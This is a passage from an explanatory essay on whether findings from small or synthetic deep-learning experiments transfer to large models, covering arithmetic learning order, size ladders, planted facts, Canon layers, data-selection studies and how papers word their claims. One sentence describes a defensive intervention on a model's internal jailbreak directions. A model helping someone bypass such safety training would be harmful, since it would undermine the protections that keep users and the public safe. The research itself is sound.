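Even the clearest entries apply only to the range researchers tested. A failure that persists up to 3 billion parameters might disappear at 300 billion. The effects of data and size may also depend on each other, since a larger network may be able to use varied data that a small one cannot. To test this, researchers could train networks of each size with two operations on letters and with fifty, using both next-token prediction and reinforcement learning. If only the large networks benefited from the extra operations, researchers could not attribute the original failure to data or size alone.

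## How can a small-scale result be tested on a larger model?

Researchers can check a small-scale result against a larger model in several ways, and a false claim would pass some of these checks easily. The least demanding check is to look for a resemblance. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, did this for arithmetic, after a much more careful small experiment. (They are not the group behind the letter puzzles.)

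One study trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers of up to three digits. People start with the units, because the carry from each column affects the next column to the left. The network learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, even when every answer in the training data was written backwards, with the units digit first.

Zhao and colleagues explain this by the correlations in the data. If one of the four numbers is in the nine hundreds, the sum is probably large, so that number's first digit is a clue to the thousands digit of the answer. The last digit of one number doesn't help predict the last digit of the answer, because the other three numbers could make it anything. The lower digits become easier to predict only once the network can roughly estimate the carry from each column. To test this, they replaced the thousands digit of every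 training answer with a random one, and the network failed to learn the other digits.

The order of learning was the same in networks with 20 and 100 million parameters, and in a pretrained language model with a billion parameters fine-tuned on the same kind of sums. But all of these networks were trained on artificial sums, and a model that learns addition from web pages might learn it in a different order.

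The check on ordinary language models was much looser. Zhao and colleagues took 50 word problems based on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and added one to six clauses to each, such as more customers buying a certain number of DVDs. All ten models tested became less accurate as the problems grew, often leaving out a number or counting it twice. These errors resemble those of a small network trained to sort numbers, which sometimes combined digits from two numbers into one. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the resemblance does not prove that the mechanism is the same.

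Almost any theory of how language models add would predict this decline. If a model handles each number correctly 98 percent of the time, it will solve about 94 percent of problems with three numbers and 83 percent of those with nine. The sorting experiment offers a more distinctive prediction. When the network sorted 6589 and 6682, the hundreds digits put the first number lower, but the units digits suggested the opposite order. The network mixed up digits in 6.6 percent of such cases, compared with 3.6 percent when the hundreds and units digits agreed. Random errors alone would not produce this difference, so looking for it in a large model would be a better test.

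### Changing one property at a time

Liu recommends interpolating between the toy system and the real one by building a series of intermediate systems, changing one property at each step. If the toy and real systems behave differently, the step where the behaviour changes shows which property to study.

Liu's example is the diffusion model whose odd behaviour a student had recreated with points in a plane. The original model was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the student had simplified both the network and the data. Liu suggested trying another of his four combinations of network and data, by keeping the complex network and cutting the data to ten photographs, one per class. If the effect still appears, it does not depend on having thousands of varied photographs, and the researchers can start simplifying the network. If it disappears, they can add images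 until it returns. Liu offers this as advice and does not report what happened.

The series can also start from the real system. In another project Liu supervised, a student tried to make artificial data more complex until the behaviour matched the real model's, but failed. The group then realized that they could simplify the real data by adjusting a parameter.

Interpolation has a weakness when properties matter only in combination. If four properties each have a simple and a realistic version, there are 16 possible systems, and a series that changes one property at a time tests only five of them. Changing the properties in another order might make the behaviour appear at a different step. An effect can also persist through every step while its cause changes, so researchers should measure both the effect and its proposed cause at each step.

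### Repeating the measurement at several sizes

A size ladder is a series of models of increasing size on which researchers repeat the same measurement. The trend across all the sizes can be more informative than agreement between any two of them. For example, Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of attention heads would have been misleading if they had tested only their smallest model.

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used the same measurement on models with 25 million and 8 billion parameters to study what happens inside a language model when its input is unlike its training data. They trained the small model on TinyStories, simple stories by GPT-4 that should contain essentially no typos. They then added typos to new stories and counted how many features of a sparse autoencoder became active. The number rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled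 words, and was nearly 30 percent higher when every word had a typo.

The larger model was Llama 3.1, and the text came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. With typos in 5 percent of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent. The number of active features rose as the researchers added typos, as it had in the small model. At the same rate of typos, GPT-4o mini lost 7 points of accuracy and GPT-5-thinking-nano lost 5, but Suresh and colleagues could not count these models' features because they had no access to their internals.

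The phenomenon therefore appears at both sizes, but two sizes are little evidence of a trend, and the models differed in more than size. The small model processed text one character at a time, a design Suresh and colleagues chose so that a typo could not change where one token ended and the next began. Llama processes longer fragments, so a typo may break a word into more tokens, and the extra tokens could activate extra features even if the model identified the word correctly. Comparing misspelled words with rare but correctly spelled words that break into the same number of tokens would help rule this out.

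### Planting invented facts in natural data

Researchers can also add a small amount of data that they control to a large model's natural training data. Chang and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took partly trained language models with up to seven billion parameters, continued training them on ordinary text, and inserted passages about things that do not exist. These invented facts could not have been in the earlier training data, and the researchers knew exactly when and how often each one appeared.

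Each time a model was trained on an invented fact, it became more likely to produce that fact, but the gain faded as training continued. The forgetting followed a power law in the number of training steps. Models forgot faster when the passages were exact duplicates, and more slowly when each training step used a larger batch of text. A small synthetic experiment could have suggested all of these effects, but here they occurred during ordinary pretraining.

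The same method could settle the question about thresholds from the coloured-shapes experiment. Researchers could vary the number of captioned pictures of an invented animal in an image model's training set. An invented animal is better than a rare real one because the training set can't contain pictures of it that the researchers didn't add.

Planting works best for causes that fit into a small part of the training data, and is of little use for properties of the whole set, such as the diversity of its tasks. Researchers who plant the facts late in training, as Chang and colleagues did, also see how a partly trained model learns new material, which may differ from how it learned at the start.

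### Intervening on the proposed cause

The strongest test of a proposed cause is to change it inside the large model and see whether the effect changes as predicted. Researchers can do this without understanding the rest of the model, which makes the extrapolator's circle less of a problem. They also need to make an equally large change elsewhere in the model for comparison, because damaging almost any part of a network can make it perform worse. Yin and Steinhardt made such a comparison when they removed attention heads, and their result went against the simple account from smaller models.

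Suresh and colleagues also tested an intervention on Llama against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They changed the internal directions involved in successful jailbreaks, which made the model more resistant to harmful prompts without weakening its general reasoning. This is evidence that those directions matter for jailbreaks, but it does not show that extra features cause the mistakes on misspelled exam questions. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the extra features and see whether accuracy recovers. If it does not, the features may be only a by-product of the confusion.

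Researchers can also train a large model from scratch with the proposed improvement built in. This is expensive, but Allen-Zhu's work on Canon layers shows that it can be informative.

### Canon layers: what the small tasks predicted

If hₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t, a Canon layer mixes in the three tokens before it by computing

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

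Each w is a list of weights that the network learns, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Allen-Zhu inserts the layer at four points in each transformer block: before and inside attention, and before and inside the MLP. Together, these layers add at most 0.15 percent to the number of parameters.

A Canon layer can help with repeated text, for example. Before an induction head can work, an earlier layer has to add information about each token to the position after it. A Canon layer does this directly. Attention can do it too, but it searches the entire text for a token that is always one place back.

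Allen-Zhu developed the layers on his five artificial tasks, each of which is meant to isolate one skill:

| Skill | What the network has to do |
|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | Follow a scrambled chain of items for a given number of links |
| Reasoning breadth | List everything an item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a valid order |
| Knowledge capacity | Memorize up to two million invented biographies |
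| Knowledge manipulation | Evaluate a nested arithmetic expression modulo 23 without writing down any steps |
| Language structure | Produce sequences that obey an artificial grammar in which single symbols are ambiguous |

On such tasks, one design may score 90 percent and another 5 percent, but chance also affects the scores. On the arithmetic task, smaller networks sometimes beat larger ones even after Allen-Zhu tried two random starting points and four learning rates. For most tasks, he therefore compares designs across three levels of difficulty and four network sizes, looking for a consistent pattern.

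In ordinary pretraining with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, by contrast, the designs differed by only one or two points on standard benchmarks, less than the random variation of two to four points between runs of the same design.

Suppose scores from repeated runs of each design have a standard deviation of one point, and design A is truly one point better than design B. The difference between a single run of each has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so B will score higher about 24 percent of the time. Averaging 16 runs of each would reduce this to about 0.2 percent, but the comparison would take 16 times as much compute.

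### Canon layers: what the large runs showed

Allen-Zhu then trained 64 larger models. Besides transformers, they included three kinds of linear model: gated linear attention (GLA), Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and Mamba2. GLA has the simplest running memory. He compares the small tasks with real pretraining at both scales:

| Finding on the small tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
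|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | A gain in every matched comparison |
| They help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Mostly the same order |
| With them, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | A match, but within the noise | Confirmed on the benchmark average |
| Linear models are poor at finding facts in a prompt | Some sign of this | Clearly confirmed |
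| Transformers learn to follow chains faster | All models guess | Nearly all models guess |

The first result is the best supported. Allen-Zhu trained transformers with and without Canon layers in four settings, using two learning rates for each design. In every setting, both runs with Canon layers beat both runs without them on the average of 13 benchmarks. If the layers made no difference, this would happen by chance in one setting out of six, and in all four about once in 1,300 attempts. The true probability is somewhat higher because the runs shared the same random seed and were not fully independent.

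The baseline was strong, which matters because almost any change could look good against a poorly trained one. Allen-Zhu's standard 8-billion-parameter transformer averaged about 62.6 on ten benchmarks, while Nvidia's transformer of similar size, trained on the same data and number of tokens, averaged 60.1.

Allen-Zhu also tested retrieval by stating five people's birth years in a prompt, spreading 2,000 tokens of unrelated text among the statements, and asking for one of the years. At 8 billion parameters, both transformers were right more than 97 percent of the time, while the best linear model was right 68 percent of the time. Several linear models had scored higher than the transformers on the standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the weakness.

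Allen-Zhu claims to have correctly predicted which linear models would benefit more from Canon layers at every size, but his benchmark results don't fully match the prediction. At 3 billion parameters, Canon layers raised the average score by 1.2 points for Mamba2 and only 0.5 for GDN, the reverse of the predicted order. The training error fits the prediction better, since it fell most for GLA and least for Mamba2 at every size. The small experiments with GDN were added in a later revision of the 2025 paper, so it is harder to be sure that this prediction came before the large runs.

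The trend across the three sizes depends on the model's design. For transformers trained on a trillion tokens, Canon layers reduced the number of tokens needed to reach the same MMLU score by 25, 32 and 28 percent, from the smallest model to the largest. For GLA, the reduction fell from 62 to 40 to 24 percent. A developer could reasonably hope that the benefit for transformers persists in somewhat larger models, but should be more doubtful about GLA. The estimates are rough, especially for the smallest models. Setting the target score a point higher or lower moves the 25 percent figure anywhere between 21 and 46 percent.

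The transformers with Canon layers also used less rotary position encoding, the usual way of giving attention information about the order of tokens. Allen-Zhu's small experiments had suggested that the two changes work well together, so the large runs combined them, and the gain can't be attributed to the layers alone. The large runs also used better data and at least ten times as many tokens as the earlier runs that showed no gain. Allen-Zhu acknowledges that he cannot tell which of these differences made the gain visible.

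Allen-Zhu had planned to judge the small tasks by real pretraining, but now thinks the small tasks are better at telling designs apart. The larger runs support him on Canon layers, because noise had hidden a real benefit. But it would be a mistake to blame every disagreement on an insensitive large experiment while counting agreement as confirmation, because then no result could count against the small tasks.

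This danger is greatest for the claim about chains, since nearly all the large models were guessing. To avoid it, researchers could plant a small number of two-link questions in the web text used to train both kinds of model and see which kind learns them first. If the linear models learned them just as quickly, the prediction would have failed. Allen-Zhu already advises developers to include such questions early in pretraining, for practical reasons.

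### Has anyone else tested Canon layers?

All of these results are Allen-Zhu's own. He has published the trained transformers but not the trained linear models, so others can check part of the work without paying for new training runs. No independent group appears to have repeated the large comparison.

One smaller outside test, reported in the documentation of the software project Forgather, compared models of 4 million parameters on TinyStories. Canon layers reduced the prediction error from 1.301 to 1.226, but the model processed 22 percent fewer tokens per second. Allen-Zhu's first version of the layers also slowed training, by about 13 percent. At that speed, training on 30 percent fewer tokens would take about 20 percent less time. He has since cut the slowdown to 2 or 3 percent.

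At 4 million parameters, a reduced version with one Canon layer per block and no position encoding ran faster than the standard model. Forgather's *Custom Canon (Canon-A + NoPE + QK-Norm)* reports that a similar version was slower than the alternatives in larger models, so the speed advantage did not carry over even though these models were still small. The similar version also had a worse prediction error, but the project drew no conclusion from this because it had chosen the learning rate to suit the standard model.

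Other developers have found similar layers useful. Several designs already mixed nearby tokens in some form before Canon layers were introduced. mlechner reports in *Flipping the Script* that when the developers of the LFM2 language models removed such layers while searching for a design, scores on some internal tests dropped significantly. Allen-Zhu also points to two open models, with 535 and 975 billion parameters, that include short-range mixing. Their developers must have thought it worth including, but we can't tell from the finished models how well they would have done without it, and neither uses exactly his design.

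### How often do small runs pick the winner?

One successful prediction is little evidence of how often small experiments can be trusted. Developers have a better record on a related problem, choosing training data. They often train small models on several candidate datasets, then train the large model on the dataset that worked best.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works by training models of various sizes on 25 datasets, with up to 100 billion tokens and three random seeds. In about 80 percent of pairs of datasets, the one that was better for a 150-million-parameter model was also better for a billion-parameter model. They also tried eight more elaborate methods, which extrapolate a curve through several sizes, but none was more accurate at predicting the better dataset with the same amount of compute.

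Guessing would be right half the time, so 80 percent is useful but far from certain. It is also an average over easy and hard choices. A developer should be able to use a small run to tell an excellent dataset from a terrible one, but may do considerably worse than 80 percent when choosing between two good ones. The larger models also had only about seven times as many parameters as the small ones, while a commercial model can have thousands of times as many as a model trained on an artificial task.

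On several benchmarks, small models did little better than guessing, so their scores were not useful for comparing the datasets. Magnusson and colleagues predicted better by using the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which can rise before the model starts getting questions right. With such measures, they could predict more than 80 percent of the comparisons on some benchmarks using 0.01 percent of the computing power.

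In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify another reason for wrong predictions. Researchers usually train every small model with the same settings to keep the comparison fair, but the best settings depend on the data. If dataset A works best with a high learning rate and dataset B with a low one, a comparison at the high rate will favour A, even if B would produce the better large model once the developer had tuned the settings for it. Wang and colleagues found that slightly different settings could change which dataset looked better.

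Tuning every small run separately would solve this, but it takes a lot of compute. They propose a method that needs less, training all the small models with a much lower learning rate than usual. In tests on 23 ways of preparing data, the resulting rankings agreed closely with those of larger, fully tuned models. They also proved that the method preserves the correct ranking for a simple class of networks. The same problem affects comparisons of network designs, so Allen-Zhu tuned the learning rate for each design, and Forgather treated its result as inconclusive.

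Both studies use natural data at every size, so they measure only the errors that come from making the network larger. Predictions from a small synthetic experiment must also hold when the data change from artificial to natural. That change could make them less accurate than the predictions in these studies, although clean artificial tasks can also reveal differences that natural data hide. The 80 percent figure is therefore not a suitable estimate for small synthetic experiments.

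### How much is a positive result worth?

The value of a test depends on how often false claims pass it. Suppose researchers have 100 claims about large models, of which 30 are true, and they build a toy experiment to test each one. These tests support 90 percent of the true claims and 60 percent of the false ones, perhaps because the researchers designed the experiments with the claims in mind. Then 27 true claims and 42 false ones get positive results, so a positive result raises the chance that a claim is true only from 30 percent to 39 percent (27 out of 69).

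Now suppose they test the claims on an intermediate system instead, such as a medium-sized model trained on natural text. True claims again show up 90 percent of the time, but false ones only 20 percent. This gives 27 true and 14 false positives, so a positive result taken alone raises the chance to 66 percent. In general, if p is the initial probability, a the rate at which true claims pass and b the rate at which false ones do, the new probability is

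pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Making the toy experiment more sensitive hardly helps. If it detected every true claim but still passed 60 percent of the false ones, a positive result would raise the chance that a claim is true to only 42 percent. Making it reject more false claims would help more.

If a claim passes both tests, the probability that it is true rises to 74 percent, provided that the tests' errors are independent. This assumption is often unrealistic, because someone who unintentionally builds the expected answer into a toy experiment may do the same in the intermediate system. The second result then adds less evidence than it seems to. A failure can be more informative than a success. Only 3 of the 30 true claims would fail the intermediate test, compared with 56 of the 70 false ones, so a claim that failed would have a 5 percent chance of being true.

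The same calculation shows why a loose resemblance is weak evidence. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that language models get worse at longer word problems if the small arithmetic network explains their errors, and a 90 percent chance if it does not. Observing the decline would raise the probability of that explanation from 30 to 31 percent.

These percentages are invented, but researchers could estimate some of the real ones. The rate at which false claims pass is the most important and probably the easiest to study. Researchers could take claims that experiments on large models have already refuted, ask people who do not know the outcome to build a toy experiment to test each claim, and count how many of the toy experiments support the claim.

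## How should a study of a small system state its claims?

A toy experiment can easily support a false claim about large models, so readers need to know whether a paper makes any claim about them. This is hard to tell in the coloured-shapes paper by Okawa and colleagues, because the abstract, the hypothesis and the disclaimer suggest different answers. It helps to sort such statements into four grades, each with its own standard of evidence.

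### Four grades of claim

A report about the small system describes what the network did, on which data and with which settings. It needs repeated runs and good controls, but no evidence about larger systems. Mistakes are still easy to make. In their paper, Okawa and colleagues describe a threshold for learning to change an object's shape, but on their project page, *Exploring Diffusion Models on a Synthetic Task*, they write that size was the concept that needed more examples. The page may describe different runs, but anyone looking for a threshold in a large model would need to know which concept had one.

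An existence proof claims only that something can happen, because it happened at least once. One success in a hundred runs is enough if the researchers can rule out a trivial cause, such as a test picture that was also in the training set. Okawa and colleagues make such a claim when they call their results, to their knowledge, the first demonstration of perfect compositional generalization on a synthetic vision problem.

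A conditional prediction states what should happen in a large model if the small system is a good guide to it. It names a control variable and a measurement that researchers could make on the large model. Researchers can make such a prediction before taking the measurement, but they need some reason to think that the same cause operates in both systems.

A claim about large models needs evidence from large models. The table gives the composition hypothesis at each grade.

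| Grade | Wording | Does the coloured-shapes experiment support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Report about the small system | In a small diffusion model trained on coloured shapes, accuracy on small blue triangles stayed low until the network learned to control colour, the slowest of the three concepts. | Yes |
| Existence proof | A diffusion model's accuracy on a new combination can stay low for much of training and then rise steeply, while its average score on the separate concepts rises steadily. | Yes |
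| Conditional prediction | If composition delays abilities in large language models, the probability they give to a correct one-word answer will start to rise at a larger model size when the question requires four facts than when it requires one equally familiar fact. | It gives a reason to test this, but no evidence about the outcome |
| Claim about large models | Composition is part of the reason why abilities emerge suddenly in large generative models. | No |

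Okawa and colleagues use wording of the fourth grade in their abstract, and in the main text they put "we hypothesize" in front of a similar claim. This is honest about how little evidence they have, but it doesn't make the claim a conditional prediction, because they don't name a measurement that could contradict it. The word "partially" makes the hypothesis even harder to refute, since it would be true if composition accounted for one percent of the effect.

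A study should choose a measurement that allows its prediction to fail. Suppose the prediction had been that image models must be larger to get three properties of an object right than to get one right. Every picture with all three right also has each one right, so that prediction could hardly fail. The version in the table avoids this problem because the answer is a single word however many facts the question requires.

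The wording also changed between versions. In an earlier workshop abstract, Okawa and colleagues described the effect of individual concepts as "multiplicatively explaining sudden emergence". In the final abstract, they made the claim more cautious by adding "partially", but also made it much broader by extending the explanation to emergent phenomena in generative models, although the final paper doesn't test it on a large model.

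### A proof of possibility

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) is more explicit about what kind of claim a small experiment can support. Some critics argue that language models only interpolate, meaning they predict new cases from their similarity to training examples. To test whether transformers can do anything else, Gray built a task on which interpolation is certain to fail.

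The task uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all change at once according to a fixed rule. In Gray's main example, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the cells in its neighbourhood (itself and the cells on either side) are 1, and 0 otherwise. Gray trained a two-layer transformer to predict several steps ahead, but never scored its predictions for one of the eight possible patterns of 0s and 1s in a neighbourhood. The network could learn the output for that pattern only indirectly, because getting it wrong causes errors at the next step in cells that training does score.

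Suppose the hidden neighbourhood is 111, for which the correct output is 1. The three neighbourhoods that differ from it in one cell (110, 101 and 011) all give 0. The three that differ in two cells give 1, and 000 gives 0. A method based on similarity lets each known case vote, with a weight w(d) that does not increase with the number of differing cells d. If votes for 1 are positive and votes for 0 are negative, the total is

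−3w(1) + 3w(2) − w(3)

Since w(1) is at least as large as w(2), this total is never positive, so the vote never favours the correct answer. Gray proves similar results for several standard statistical methods.

After 50 passes through the training data, the transformer had recovered the missing output in 8 of 80 runs. With 220 passes, it succeeded in 47 of 60 runs on neighbourhoods where it had failed at first. Either result is enough to show that the transformer can recover the output, but readers need both to judge how often it does. Gray gives only the second in the conclusion.

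Gray calls the result a proof of possibility, not performance. It is a single counterexample, which is enough to refute the claim that transformers cannot in principle do more than interpolate. Gray says in the abstract that the result does not show when such behaviour arises in large-scale language training.

The title's claim that transformers "can" do this is modest, but still somewhat broader than the result. The network had seen seven of the eight parts of the rule, and Gray confirmed that two steps of the automaton contain enough information to work out the eighth. Success also depended on the training method. On a rule with a five-cell neighbourhood, all ten runs succeeded when Gray fed the network's predicted probabilities back in as input for the next step. Only one run in ten succeeded when Gray first rounded the predictions to 0 or 1, and none did when the network predicted a single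 step.

Language models do not normally train in this way, so Gray added a second task with ordinary next-token training. The network had to identify and apply pairs of operations on integers, each time with one of 49 pairs missing from the training data. On the four missing pairs that Gray analyzed in detail, the network's average accuracy ranged from 28 to 73 percent, while the similarity-based methods reached at most 18 percent. The second task makes the result more relevant to language models, but Gray has no proof that interpolation must fail on it.

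In the three-cell task, accuracy on the hidden case stayed near zero until accuracy on the other cases passed about 85 percent, then rose sharply. Gray also speculates that, if this pattern transfers to large models, a language model may begin to compute rules absent from its training data once it is competent enough in a domain. To make this testable, Gray would have to specify how to measure competence in, say, chemistry, and how to establish that the training text did not contain a rule. Researchers could avoid the second problem by inventing a rule and including its consequences, but not the rule itself, in the training text.

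### Possible causes and actual causes

An existence proof concerns the system in which something happened, but Okawa and colleagues want to explain something that other people observed in different systems. Philosophers of science distinguish a how-possibly explanation, which is an account of how a phenomenon could have come about, from a how-actually explanation, which identifies what caused it.

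The philosopher Emily Sullivan illustrates the difference in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If fewer than 30 percent of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. This repeats until no coin moves. By then the board is segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

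The model shows that individual preferences could segregate a city without institutional racism, but not that they ever did. The coins would move in exactly the same way even if institutional racism had caused all the segregation in real cities.

Link uncertainty is Sullivan's term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about. Schelling published his segregation model in 1971, and Sullivan cites studies from the early 1990s as the first limited evidence that mild preferences about neighbors are an actual cause of segregation. More such evidence would not make the model redundant, because people could still use it to understand why mild preferences are enough to produce segregation.

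Sullivan's main argument is that link uncertainty limits understanding more than a model's complexity does. We learn the same thing about cities whether Schelling used coins or a computer. Similarly, if Okawa and colleagues had worked out every detail of how their small network draws a blue triangle, they would have described that network better but had no more evidence about Stable Diffusion. Those details could still help someone decide what to look for in Stable Diffusion, which might help reduce link uncertainty later.

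A researcher with a how-possibly explanation should write that composition "could explain" sudden emergence, and keep "explains" for a cause confirmed in the large model. Even "could" needs support, in this case a reason to think that increasing a model's size can have the same effect as training it longer.

Researchers who are confident in a result from a small system but unsure whether it holds in large models should say exactly that. A reader of the claim "composition may drive emergence" cannot tell whether the small experiment was inconclusive or nobody has tested the large model. Two sentences would be clearer: "In our network, accuracy on the new combination stayed low until the network had learned the slowest concept. We have not tested whether this also happens in large models."

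### Four views of what small systems are for

In *Combinatorial Tasks as Model Systems of Deep Learning*, Edelman (2024) defends research on simple, mathematically well-defined tasks. Edelman argues that training on simple data can still produce rich and unexpected results, and that understanding them can help solve basic puzzles about deep learning. The dissertation's five case studies include modular addition and sparse parities, in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of a few relevant bits are 1. Edelman uses such tasks to study, among other questions, why abilities emerge suddenly during training and how a network's width affects learning. These puzzles also arise in large models, but solving one in a small network gives only a how-possibly explanation until someone checks that it holds in large models too.

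Simon and colleagues compare simple solvable cases to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can analyze exactly and use to build intuition about more complicated atoms. They expect such cases to contribute to a general theory of how networks learn. They want this theory to make numerical predictions that experiments could refute, and to be "humble", meaning explicit about where it stops working. By this standard, a small study should state its claims as numbers wherever it can and report the range of sizes and settings over which its result held.

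Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) are more sceptical. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, they discuss odd phenomena that attract a lot of research but rarely matter in practice. Two examples are grokking and double descent. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the number of parameters increases. They report that studies of how language models scale generally do not show double descent, and that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have failed. Yet 149 papers at one 2024 conference mentioned grokking, double descent or a third such phenomenon.

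They argue that an explanation of only one of these phenomena may be no more useful than the solution to a puzzle. The phenomena are valuable for testing broad theories of learning, since a theory that fails on one of them needs revision. Double descent, for example, led researchers to reconsider the role of memorization in learning.

This is a good reason not to spend much effort explaining why colour came last in one dataset of shapes. But Jeffares and van der Schaar restrict their argument to phenomena that are not prominent in practice, so critics who apply it to a small study must first show that the study's subject is not prominent. Large image models often fail to combine concepts, so the argument does not apply to studies of that failure.

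Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, would start with the large model. They imagine a "Newformer", a new kind of model that outperforms every transformer but costs too much to train again. Smaller versions lack its interesting behaviours, so researchers can learn about the Newformer only by studying the original. They argue that researchers should find out what models do before asking why, because methods that depend on a model's internal details often become useless when the design changes.

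The thought experiment assumes that small versions lack the behaviour, but with a real model researchers have to check, and the small versions often have it. The argument about priorities is stronger. Holtzman and colleagues recount that people first noticed transformer language models copying from their input, and that this observation led to the discovery of induction heads.

They also propose a measure of how much a simple rule explains about a model's behaviour. If M is the model's output and B is what the rule predicts from the input, the measure is

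I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B)

H(M) is the uncertainty about the output, in bits, and H(M | B) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the rule's prediction.

The same calculation could give "partially explaining" a definite meaning. Suppose a large image model draws half of requests correctly, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will succeed on the next one. If a rule based on the number of concepts in the request predicts both successes and failures correctly 90 percent of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, and the rule accounts for about half of the uncertainty. If the rule is right only 60 percent of the time, it accounts for about 3 percent. This calculation wouldn't show that the number of concepts causes the failures, but it would distinguish a rule that explains a large part of the uncertainty from one that explains a negligible part.

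A study meant to explain a known failure of large models should begin by describing that failure in measurable terms, as Holtzman and colleagues recommend. Okawa and colleagues partly did this with Stable Diffusion's coloured pandas, although they showed examples of the failure without measuring how often it occurred. Researchers studying modular addition may have no such failure to explain. They can still report what they found, and if they want to say more, making the numerical predictions that Simon and colleagues ask for would be a good way to do it.

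### Does a small study have to show transfer?

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the coloured-shapes paper as a poster in 2023. The paper included the check on celebrity portraits but did not test its hypothesis on a large model, so such a test was not essential for acceptance.

One argument for being stricter is that small experiments need few resources, so researchers can produce many of them, and readers have little time to work out which ones matter. Jeffares and van der Schaar sympathize with the view that a theory without practical implications is little more than a formal exercise. But they do not propose a transfer test as a condition of publication, and they acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how useful research will turn out to be.

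Requiring every small study to include a test on a large model would exclude some good work. Many university groups that can train a network on 5,000 small pictures could not afford to train a large image model. For an existence proof, a large-model test could even be less convincing than the small one because, as Gray points out, the large model's training data may already have contained something similar.

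If conferences accepted only small studies whose results held in large models, they would also distort the published record, because the failures would go unpublished.

It therefore makes more sense for reviewers to require large-model evidence only from papers that make claims about large models, and to accept a well-designed test whatever its result. Other papers should be publishable if their claims stay within the first three grades. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before an experiment. Researchers who preregister a conditional prediction cannot adjust it after seeing the large model's results.

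Some checks on large models take fairly little compute. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports controlled experiments in which the variety of the data mattered more than the amount. It also reports a test of whether large pretrained vision models have a similar internal structure, which does not require retraining them. A match would show that the structure exists in large models, but not that varied data produced it.

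### Does a general disclaimer help?

If a disclaimer limits what a paper claims, some other sentence in the paper should be narrower because of it. Okawa and colleagues could have left theirs out without changing the abstract, the hypothesis about large neural networks or the advice to practitioners, all of which claim more than the disclaimer allows. A careful reader can use the disclaimer to reinterpret these passages, but has to do so without help from the paper.

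The disclaimer is also weaker than it first appears. Okawa and colleagues write that their observations are not "definitive conclusions" that people can transfer directly, but a reader could agree and still believe that the results probably hold for Stable Diffusion. Their statement of what the study does offer is more useful, because other researchers can learn from it what to look for.

Many readers will never see any of this, because the conference's web page for Okawa and colleagues' paper shows the title and abstract but not the disclaimer. The subtitle does give some warning by mentioning a synthetic task.

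Later papers can also omit such warnings when they summarize a result. According to the abstract of *Dynamics of Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, prior work showed that "text-conditioned diffusion models" can learn to manipulate concepts and generalize to new combinations. The abstract does not name this work, but the description fits the coloured-shapes study, except that the network in that study received labels instead of text. The summary does not mention the labels or the artificial pictures.

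Titles can be improved without losing much. Ramesh et al. (2023) titled their study of synthetic tasks *How Capable Can a Transformer Become?*, which is a very broad question. A later version is titled *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, which specifies the ability and the type of model. Both versions mention the synthetic tasks in the subtitle.

The most reliable method is to put the limit in the same sentence as the claim, so that anyone who quotes one is likely to quote the other. Gray does this in the abstract. Okawa and colleagues could have made most of the disclaimer unnecessary by writing, "On a synthetic task, the ability to combine concepts appeared suddenly, which suggests a possible but untested explanation for emergence in large generative models."

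### What a paper should state

A paper that hopes to teach something about large models should state five things, illustrated here with the composition hypothesis:

1. The target system and the behaviour to be explained. "Large neural networks" is too vague. "Pretrained language models of increasing size, answering questions that require several facts" is specific enough to test.
2. The kind of finding that the researchers expect to transfer. Here it is the effect of a control variable, the number of abilities a task requires. They do not expect the number of training steps or the internal mechanism to carry over.
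3. What the small system left out. The coloured shapes had no written prompts, no scenes with several objects and no misleading labels, and the experiment did not vary the size of the network.
4. The result they expect in the large model. The probability of the correct one-word answer should start to rise at a larger model size for four-fact questions than for one-fact questions, ideally with an estimate of how much larger.
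5. The result that would refute the prediction. If both probabilities start to rise at the same model size, even though the models know the individual facts equally well, the prediction is wrong.
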